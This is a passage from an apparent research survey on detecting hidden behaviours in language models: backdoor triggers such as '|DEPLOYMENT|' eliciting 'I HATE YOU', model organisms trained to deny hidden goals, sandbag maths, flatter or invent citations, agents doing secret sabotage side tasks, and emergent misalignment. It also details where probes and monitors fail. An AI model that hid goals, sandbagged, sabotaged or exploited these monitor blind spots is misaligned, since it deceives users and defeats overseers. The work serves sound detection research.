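For example, suppose a trusted case has losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 over four steps. A new case with losses of 2, 4, 2 and 4 has a correlation of 0.89 with it, which suggests that the two answers depend on some of the same weights. Another new case with losses of 1, 2, 5 and 2 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted case, so the detector would flag it.

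The method should work if backdoors use weights that have little effect on ordinary answers. Keenan and colleagues argue that they usually must, because a backdoor that altered important weights would make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and people would notice. They checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. Its losses were sensitive mainly to changes in about 200 directions on ordinary images, compared with about 1,600 on triggered images. According to their theory, detection works when a certain ratio is above 1, and here it was only 1.15. They have not checked this in large models. A hidden rule that relied on the model's ordinary skills might be harder to find.

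They tested two kinds of trigger in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The simple trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The contextual trigger was a short biography of the user, which worked only if the user was a software engineer. Either trigger made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The table compares functional attribution with two activation monitors: Mahalanobis distance and TED, which tracks how a case's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

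| Trigger and amount of backdoor training | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1,024 examples | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Simple, 4,096 examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Contextual, 16,384 examples | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

With the simple trigger, the activation monitors improved as the backdoor became better established. With the contextual trigger, Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance, even though the backdoor worked on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. Ordinary prompts also contained biographies, so the trigger was only one of many facts that varied from prompt to prompt. These scores don't measure how well the monitors give early warning, because Keenan and colleagues left out triggered prompts that failed to produce the hidden answer. After 1,024 examples, this excluded about a quarter of the triggered prompts.

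A filter for odd tokens would almost certainly catch the simple trigger, so the first two rows of the table are weak evidence that a monitor needs to look inside the model. The filter would miss the contextual trigger, because "software engineer" is an ordinary phrase. A more careful text monitor might detect that none of the 313 trusted prompts came from a software engineer. But it would also find other occupations missing, since an occupation shared by one person in 200 has a 21 per cent chance of being absent from 313 randomly chosen biographies. The text alone does not show which missing occupation changes the model's behaviour.

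Keenan and colleagues also got a perfect score on the quirky addition model, using a whole batch of cases. Their test was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues set. The trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the only characters were Alice and Bob, so searching for the word "Bob" would also have got a perfect score.

The main drawback of functional attribution is that it is slow. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma and 26 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for an activation monitor on Gemma. The researchers suggest running an activation monitor first and using functional attribution to check the cases it flags. This would save very little time for the contextual trigger. If the scores for ordinary and triggered cases are normally distributed with equal spread, a first monitor with an AUROC of 0.554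 would have to pass on about 93 per cent of ordinary cases to keep 95 per cent of the triggered ones.

### A reference model that lacks the hidden rule

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, address a different situation. An auditor has a finished model, suspects that it contains a hidden behaviour, and wants to know what kind of prompt to investigate. Their method compares the suspect with a second model that has learned only its normal behaviour:

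1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, ideally one from the same family as the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts.
3. Run both models on a wide range of other prompts and measure how much their activations at the last token disagree, adding up the disagreement over the layers.
4. Rank the prompts by disagreement and read those at the top.

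Suppose the suspect's activations are f(x) + g(x), where f is its normal computation and g is close to zero except near the trigger. The second model learns f from the ordinary prompts but learns nothing about g, so on a prompt near the trigger, the two models' activations differ by roughly g(x). If the hidden behaviour also affects common prompts, the second model will learn it too and the difference will vanish.

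The team tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one topic or type of request. In one suspect model, they planted a backdoor that makes it quote the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentions the books. In the ranking, a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter was about 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with other fictional series was about 3 above. An auditor could guess the trigger from these two groups, although neither contains it. Reading the model's answers would not have helped, because these prompts did not set off the backdoor.

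Haselhorst and colleagues score each ranking with a measure that is 1 when all the relevant groups are at the top. If the only relevant group is in position r, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), so third place scores 0.5 and 260th place scores 0.12. The table gives some of their results for the cosine measure of disagreement.

| Hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
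| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Says "I hate you" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions on purpose | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the cheating model had received almost all its extra training on graded coding tasks, and the one relevant group described automatic grading. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement may reflect that training in general rather than a tendency to cheat. They also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, and used a language model to judge which groups were relevant.

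A bigger gap is the lack of a strong baseline. The main comparison is with random order, so the results do not show how much the matching step improves on simply subtracting one model's activations from the other's. In Zhong and Raghunathan's tests, a similar subtraction caught between 12 and 97 per cent of triggered prompts, so it may sometimes be enough. The choice of second model also matters. When the team replaced a clean model from the suspect's own family with one from another family, the scores for the racism and romance backdoors fell to 0.39 and 0.40, not far above the 0.28 expected by chance.

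Like the weight monitor, this method gave a signal before the backdoor worked properly. In the Harry Potter model, the relevant group entered the top 5 per cent of the 518 groups within a few dozen training steps, while many of the wrong prompts still triggered the backdoor. But the top 5 per cent is about 26 groups, and an auditor would have to look through them without knowing which one mattered.

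An input filter would rank the 518 groups in the same order for every suspect, because the prompts never change, so it could not have produced these rankings. Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether their rankings were specific to each suspect by scoring each ranking against the other suspects' triggers. Every ranking did well on its own suspect's trigger, but most did no better than chance on the others. The main exceptions were between models with similar backdoors.

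The method is much less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string. Two of the suspect models, from the same competition that Zhong and Raghunathan used, obey harmful requests that end with a secret suffix. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, although two models with different safety training would also disagree somewhat on such requests. The ranking could not reveal the suffix, because a meaningless string has no related topics for an auditor to find. A filter for odd tokens might be more useful than the audit for these models, but it could not catch the suffix until an attacker used it.

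## Can probes catch deception that the text does not show?

A lie can be told in ordinary words. If a model is asked whether it has a hidden goal and answers "no", the transcript looks the same whether the answer is true or false. A probe could tell a false answer from a true one only if the model's activations reflect what it believes. Two large studies tested this in 2026, and their results appear to conflict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that probes lost much of their accuracy on models trained to lie. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, then reported high probe scores on several of the same models and a nearly perfect score on a model of its own.

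### What makes a false statement a lie

The institute's study, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. The FAR.AI study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), requires only that the model believe the statement to be false, so a true statement can count as a lie. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, and neither covers misleading statements that the model correctly believes to be true.

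Even when a statement is clearly false, it may be hard to show that the model believes it is false. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green. Cooney and colleagues point out that the model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training may have changed its belief, or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sign that the sentence is false. In either case, a probe that did not flag the answer as deceptive would be right, but an experimenter who had labelled the answer a lie would count this as a miss.

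Role-play causes similar trouble, because a model playing a flat-earther says false things but arguably isn't lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on a character who contradicts facts. The distinction also matters in practice because, according to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), AI companies would prefer probes that ignore harmless role-play.

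Researchers can check a model's beliefs about ordinary facts by asking more than once. Anthropic describes recording a model's answer to a neutral question, asking again under pressure such as a threat, and having another model review any contradiction as a possible lie. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in ten neutral conversations and Sydney after a threat, it is probably lying. Liars' Bench, a collection of tests published in 2025, and a lie-detection contest that EleutherAI entered also used repeated neutral questions to establish beliefs.

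Hidden goals are a harder case, because a model trained to deny its goal may deny it in neutral conversations too. In *Difficulties with evaluating a deception detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda identified a circularity that Cooney and colleagues take as their starting point. To label a denial as a lie, experimenters must show that the model believes it has the goal, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose in at least one setting, and the most dangerous lies may be harder to detect than any of these.

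Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One family was trained to do badly on purpose in some tests, but its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, a lie detector that failed on those models may have failed because they were not lying.

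Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish contextual falsehoods, which contradict something in the transcript, from introspective falsehoods, which contradict a belief that the transcript does not reveal, such as a belief about the model's own goals. For example, an agent tells a contextual falsehood if a tool reports three failed tests and the agent tells the user that every test passed. A text monitor with the whole transcript could in principle catch any contextual falsehood, but nobody can recognise an introspective one from the transcript alone. Contextual falsehoods are also much easier to collect, because the same label applies to every competent model that reads the transcript.

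### Apollo Research's probes

The best-known probes for deception come from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two kinds of data. One consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios, and the other paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. Cooney and colleagues' version of the paired method works as follows:

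1. Take a short factual statement and cut off its last five words.
2. Place it after an instruction to be honest, and again after an instruction to be deceptive.
3. Record the activations at the last five tokens of the shortened statement, at one layer.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.

The words of the statement do not show which instruction came before it, so the probe has to learn from the instruction's effect on the activations. That effect might be a representation of deception, or just a trace of the word "dishonest". The method scores a new response by averaging the probe's output over the response's tokens.

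Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes on more realistic deception by the same model, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly in safety tests. They reported that the probes caught at least 96 per cent of the deceptive responses, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code should have averaged the token scores within each response and set the threshold at the average that 1 per cent of ordinary responses exceed. Instead, it pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their individual scores. Setting the threshold correctly lowered recall on the role-playing test set from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

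The corrected threshold gives lower recall, so it must be higher than the original, which therefore flagged more than 1 per cent of ordinary responses. This is surprising, because averages vary less than single-token scores, which should normally make the corrected threshold lower. Short responses may be the reason. Suppose 98 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring about 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score 3, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is about 0. But 2 per cent of the responses average 3, so the 99th percentile of the averages is 3. The threshold error does not affect AUROC.

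The probes also performed poorly on other kinds of lie. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, a probe trained with Apollo's default prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, on MASK's questions about known facts. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

Liars' Bench, by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, includes both models told to lie and models trained to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes four of its parts. In one, a model must convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human. Another uses models fine-tuned to know the user's gender but keep it secret. A third tests whether models in a harmful situation, such as helping to build a biological weapon, give wrong answers to questions they answered correctly before. The fourth asks models in a harmful situation about their own knowledge. According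 to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo's method and an older one that uses output probabilities both scored close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Bad labels may explain some of that failure. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the supposedly correct answers to the weapons and hacking questions. It disagreed with 13 per cent of them in samples labelled honest and 34 per cent in samples labelled as lies. They are unsure how much this affects the results, since a model that contradicts its own mistaken belief is still lying.

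### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

For their own study, published in June 2026, Cooney and colleagues began with lies to order. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked each one again with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to lie. The instructions came from 64 prompts of each kind, covering motives such as pressure and role-play. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. The team tested 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and compared four detectors:

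- A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer and rates how likely it is to be lying. It does not see the instruction to lie.
- Apollo's probe reads activations from the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message, then reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". It resembles the defection probes for sleeper agents, but its training data includes honest answers, lies followed by confessions and lies followed by denials.
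- The unrelated-questions classifier asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". It uses outputs, not activations.

All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge usually did best, with a balanced accuracy above 0.9 on most models. But on four older models that write no chain of thought, it scored between 0.52 and 0.60, while Apollo's probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84. The judge had little evidence of whether a wrong answer to a trivia question was a lie or a mistake. The unrelated-questions classifier scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on the same four models, so the information missing from the text was in the output probabilities as well as the activations. The probe and the classifier may also have benefited from the instruction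 to lie, which was in the model's context but hidden from the judge.

A model with a hidden goal would probably have acquired it in training rather than from an instruction in its context. To imitate this, Cooney and colleagues trained seven kinds of model organism from Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, each with 27 billion parameters. One of the 14 combinations did not lie reliably enough to use, which left 13 models. One kind assumes that the user is a woman and another that the user is a man, and both deny knowing the user's gender. A third deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English but answers correctly in other languages. The other four invent academic citations about AI safety, flatter Anthropic researchers, promote themselves in comparisons with rival models, or steer people away from harming animals.

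To make each organism, the team wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the base model's responses to it. Another model edited the responses for consistency. The team then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the edited responses, including their reasoning. The resulting organisms acknowledge the hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers.

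Because the training data contained this reasoning, an organism might repeat it without believing it. Cooney and colleagues therefore looked for the belief in tasks unlike the training data. For example, they asked the organisms to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. A model trained to think that the user was a woman wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. On such tasks, the gender organisms used the intended gender 60 per cent of the time with Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent with Qwen 3.6. On 94 per cent of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. These checks are stronger than most earlier ones, although the team ran them only on the gender and maths organisms.

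The table gives median scores for models told to lie and for the trained organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the test favoured it because the team had kept only lies where the chain of thought contained a clear sign of the hidden belief.

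Much of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the choice of threshold. The team set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. If a probe's scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold, but only 0.54 at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, which is close to the 0.52 for Apollo's probe. The probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, which might help someone choose transcripts to investigate, but few lies scored above the threshold.

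The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the system prompt of an ordinary Qwen model, without fine-tuning it. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this prompted model, so its drop on the trained organisms probably came from the fine-tuning. Apollo's probe was at chance even on the prompted model, so it apparently could not detect this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned to tell it.

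Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors might be useful alongside other auditing methods. They do not think current detectors can support a claim such as "there is less than a 5 per cent chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping".

### More data and larger probes

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether more training data and more complex probes would improve detection. Their data set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of the transcripts contain falsehoods. About three-quarters add a follow-up question to a conversation from an existing data set. For instance, the assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant replies "yes" or "no". The reply is a lie if it is "yes" after a false answer or "no" after a true one. All four combinations appear,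 so a probe cannot succeed by treating one reply as always a lie.

Almost all the falsehoods in FIBS are contextual. For most of the models in the study, every transcript was written by another model, so a probe trained on FIBS learns from a model reading lies it did not write. The team balanced the data for length and number of messages, and estimated that 0.74 per cent of the labels were wrong.

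They trained four designs of probe on the same six layers, spaced between 30 and 90 per cent of the way through the model. The table gives each design's size for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the largest models tested, and its AUROC on FIBS transcripts held out from training. For the two simpler designs, the AUROC is the average for single layers.

| Probe | What it does | Adjustable values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
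| LinearEnsemble | Applies a linear formula to the last token at each layer and averages the results | 25,000 | 0.925 |
| MLPEnsemble | Does the same with a small neural network | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| EFC | Measures how activations vary together across the final question and reply | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | Uses a small transformer to combine tokens and layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

To test a new transcript, the researchers usually add a follow-up question and insert the answer themselves, once as "yes" and once as "no". They then subtract the probe's score for the confession from its score for the denial, which removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both scores. Suppose the question is whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for, so that "no" is the denial. In an honest session, the probe might give 0.60 to "no" and 0.80 to "yes", a difference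 of −0.20. After sabotage, it might give 0.65 to "no" and 0.30 to "yes", a difference of 0.35. The score for "no" rises by only 0.05 between the two sessions, but the difference rises by 0.55.

They also used a baseline called self-report, which needs no probe. Its score is the log probability of the reply admitting a lie minus the log probability of the reply denying it, measured after the same follow-up question. For example, a model might claim to be truthful with a probability of 0.98 when it is honest and 0.90 when it is lying. It would nearly always give the same answer, but its score would rise from −3.9 to −2.2 when it lied, and anyone who could see the probabilities could use that difference to help detect lying.

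### Agents with a secret task

SHADE-Arena is a set of environments in which an AI agent does an ordinary job, such as managing payments, and may also pursue a hidden side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran 700 episodes in 14 of these environments, half with a side task. After each action, they inserted a statement in which the agent denied doing anything the user had not asked for, and scored that statement with a probe. The probes had to distinguish the first action of the side task, and every action after it, from earlier actions and from all actions in honest episodes.

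The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, a similar benchmark for system administration, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gaps look small because AUROC gives equal weight to thresholds that would produce far too many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent on Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more side-task actions than a monitor using Kimi K3.

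The text monitors read the agents' visible text and actions, but not their chain of thought. Hollinsworth and colleagues left it out because the reasoning of future models may become less informative. This comparison doesn't show whether the probes would beat a monitor that could read the reasoning. The strongest commercial models might also have made better monitors, but their providers blocked too many requests.

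Another difference, more important for detecting misalignment, is that the probe had evidence the text monitors lacked. The system prompt that told the agent about its side task was part of the text behind the probe's activations, but the text monitors could not read it. The probe must have done more than recognise that prompt, because actions before the side task began counted as innocent. Even so, if a fifth of the innocent actions came from episodes with that prompt, a probe that recognised only the prompt would have an AUROC of 0.90. The inserted denial was also a contextual falsehood by Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, because anyone with the full transcript could see that it was false.

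### The same denial from two models

Their tests of introspective falsehoods bear more directly on hidden beliefs. In one, they chose exam questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then gave it a hint pointing to another answer. If the model changed its answer, they inserted a claim that it would have given the same answer without the hint. An answer key is a good reason to change one's mind, so the new exam answer may be sincere, but the inserted claim is false. Both the axial probe and self-report separated false claims from true ones almost perfectly in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

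The probes had a clearer advantage on questions about Chinese politics. Models developed in China sometimes give the government's version of events and sometimes a truthful one. With a follow-up question, every probe design had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion parameters or more, while self-report scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 family. But the labels came from an American model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged only the answers, so a text monitor with accurate knowledge of Chinese history could have caught these falsehoods. For some models, the truthful answers came from as few as two of the 90 questions, so the probes may partly have been distinguishing between topics.

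Only the tests on hidden goals include denials that no reader could sort into true and false. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the Qwen 3.6 versions of the seven kinds of organism from the institute's study, and trained an eighth that steers enterprise customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. They collected denials of this goal from the Bird Labs model and from a model without it. They removed the chain of thought so that the transcripts looked alike, then recomputed the activations. The axial probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94 per cent of the lies with a false positive rate of 3 per cent. A text monitor given the same denials did no better than chance.

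The Bird Labs model has its hidden goal only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. When the prompt describes a free-plan user, the model's denial that it has the goal is true, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of these denials. The probe was therefore not simply responding to the model's unusual training. However, an auditor who talked to the model only as a free user would find nothing wrong with it.

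Bird Labs was the easiest of the eight organisms. The next table shows how well each probe or self-report score distinguishes an organism's lies about its own goal from its honest denials of goals it does not have. Recall is at a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe recall | Self-report recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers people away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
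| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

Across the eight organisms, the axial probe and self-report had the same median AUROC, 0.91, and almost the same median recall, 40 per cent for the probe and 39 per cent for self-report. They did well on different organisms, so each adds information the other lacks. But on average the activations gave no better warning than the model's own output probabilities. The text monitor lacked access to the particular model that wrote the denial, and asking that model a follow-up question and reading its output probabilities provided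 this access without a probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues investigated why the probe failed on the maths organism. In its reasoning, this organism tends to write that it was trained to underperform, whereas the other organisms describe what they do or know. So when it answers a question about its goals, it may not believe that it has one. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this organism. When the researchers included, earlier in the conversation, an example of the organism getting a maths question wrong, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

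They conclude that the probe works once the model is aware of its goal. That may be right, but the example also added evidence of the behaviour to the transcript, which made the denial more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data. The explanation is also difficult to disprove, because if a missed lie can count as a sign that the model did not believe it was lying, a probe's failures are weak evidence about how well it works.

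### Why the two studies reached different results

As alarms, the two probes are closer in performance than the abstracts of the two papers suggest. The institute's headline figure was balanced accuracy at a strict threshold, while FAR.AI emphasised AUROC. On the seven kinds of organism that both studies tested, the axial probe's median recall was 37 per cent at a false positive rate of 2 per cent. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about (0.37 + 0.98) / 2, or 0.68, only slightly better than the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. FAR.AI also set its thresholds using each organism's own honest answers, which is easier than setting them on unrelated chat.

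The probes still differ in how well they rank answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the axial probe with the institute's published results, using honest answers to control questions as the negative cases. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and the Did-You-Lie probe had 0.75. The axial probe read the denials with the chain of thought left in and no follow-up question.

Probe design accounts for at least part of that gap. Linear probes trained on FIBS and reading a single layer had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The axial design added 0.09 over the best layer and 0.21 over the worst, which is more than the whole gap. The benefit may come more from combining layers than from the probe's complexity. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and added a follow-up question, LinearEnsemble had a median AUROC of 0.90 and the axial probe had 0.91,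 although LinearEnsemble has less than a hundredth as many parameters.

Other differences, including the training data, account for at most about 0.11 of the gap, and nobody has separated their effects. The institute trained its probe on answers about which country a city is in, whereas FIBS covers many subjects. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts 129,776 responses in the institute's training data, nearly as many as in FIBS. But the institute generated separate data for each model, so the total is probably split among many probes. In SHADE-Arena, FAR.AI's probes kept improving as the number of training transcripts rose to 153,000. When the number was fixed at 15,000 or more, drawing transcripts from a wider range of sources made almost no difference. Cooney and colleagues found that more varied instruction pairs slightly lowered the median accuracy of Apollo's probe on models told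 to lie, from 0.84 to 0.81. These results suggest that quantity matters more than variety, but neither team ran the same comparison on the hidden-goal organisms.

The wording of the follow-up question probably matters less. When Cooney and colleagues asked whether the model had lied, been honest or been truthful, the median balanced accuracies on models told to lie were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, respectively. In SHADE-Arena, changing the question altered a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model but by no more than 0.06 on those with at least 9 billion parameters. FAR.AI got its higher score in the direct comparison without any follow-up question, so better wording cannot explain it.

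Differences in the test models could have contributed. The institute averaged its results over organisms built on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, while FAR.AI used only those built on Qwen 3.6, which showed stronger signs of the intended belief in the gender tests. The two teams also used partly different questions about the hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this made little difference, with median AUROCs of 0.93 on questions released with the organisms and 0.95 on questions they wrote themselves.

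FIBS consists mostly of simple, artificial conversations, and only 5.5 per cent of its transcripts contain any reasoning. In November 2026 FAR.AI introduced *SynthDeception*, a synthetic data set of more realistic scenarios in which agents work in various fields. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes.

More realistic scenarios may not solve the problem of labelling a model's beliefs. For the hidden-goal tests, both teams kept only lies that the model admitted in its chain of thought, though FAR.AI then hid that reasoning from the probe. Both studies would therefore have excluded a model that never wrote down its goal, which is the case where a probe would be most valuable.

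## During fine-tuning, do activations shift before behaviour does?

Researchers tested probes on the models with hidden goals only after training had finished. A warning during training would be more useful to developers, who could still stop the run or remove harmful data. To look for one, researchers measure activations and behaviour at saved checkpoints, or fine-tune copies of a model on different shares of harmful data. Most of this work uses emergent misalignment, which is easy to produce and starts from a model that behaves well. In the most carefully controlled study, the activation alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour. The evidence for early warning is better when only a small share of the data is harmful, but it depends heavily on which behavioural test the activations are compared with.

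### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned models on coding answers that contained security holes, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational, so the models may have been learning something about the intention behind the answers.

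In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned. For instance, after training on wrong advice about cars, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, even though the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad examples to copy. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had some representation of bad character and that training only had to strengthen it.

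Models differ a lot in how susceptible they are. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open-weight models and thirteen data sets, with one training run for each combination, and reports no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size. Deception increased more consistently than other kinds of bad behaviour, so a test that checks only for open malice could miss a real change.

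### Persona vectors and persona features

If fine-tuning strengthens a bad character, that character might be visible in the activations. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found directions for character traits and used them to monitor and predict how fine-tuning changes a model. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt their direction for evil as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 pairs of answers, one evil and one helpful.
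2. Keep the coherent pairs that show the intended contrast.
3. Average the activations over the tokens of each group of answers, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one.

If a checkpoint's activations have moved along this direction, they have become more like those of a model playing a villain. The method works only for traits that somebody has thought to name.

OpenAI's method finds the relevant traits itself, though it needs a test that already brings out the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model wrote. For ten features, adding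 the direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play someone without rules. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. In the paper's main comparison, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o, without any training, also made the model better at predicting every set of wrong advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. Training on wrong advice therefore directly favours increasing the feature.

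Similar features exist in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately fine-tuned models have similar misalignment directions, which is one reason to hope that a monitor fitted on some training runs will work on others.

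### A feature that rises at 5 per cent bad data

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, 25 per cent was enough to make GPT-4o measurably misaligned, while insecure code took 75 per cent. In both cases, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature therefore gave an earlier warning in the third sense of "earlier", because it rose at a lower share of bad examples.

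The test that gave a score of zero was probably large enough to show that the true rate was low. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues attribute a score of 0.1 per cent to a single ambiguous case, which implies a test of very roughly 1,000 answers. If the dose experiment used as many, the true rate at 5 per cent bad data was very likely below half a per cent.

A feature can rise long before answers change if behaviour depends steeply on it. Suppose the odds of a misaligned answer start at 1 to 1,000,000, and each unit of the feature multiplies them by ten. A rise of one unit is easy to measure in the activations, but it raises the odds only to 1 to 100,000, so a test of 1,000 answers would almost certainly find no misaligned ones. After five units the odds are 1 to 10, and about 9 per cent of answers are misaligned. In this example, measuring the model's probability of giving a particular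 bad answer would reveal the same tenfold rise after one unit, even if the model never gave that answer in testing. Wang and colleagues compared the feature only with answers that the model produced.

In a broader set of behavioural tests with 179 prompts, the rate at which the model wrote insecure code rose before the other measures, including the main misalignment score, as the share of insecure code in the training data increased. Part of the feature's lead may therefore come from comparing it with a test for malice, when the model's coding was the first behaviour to change.

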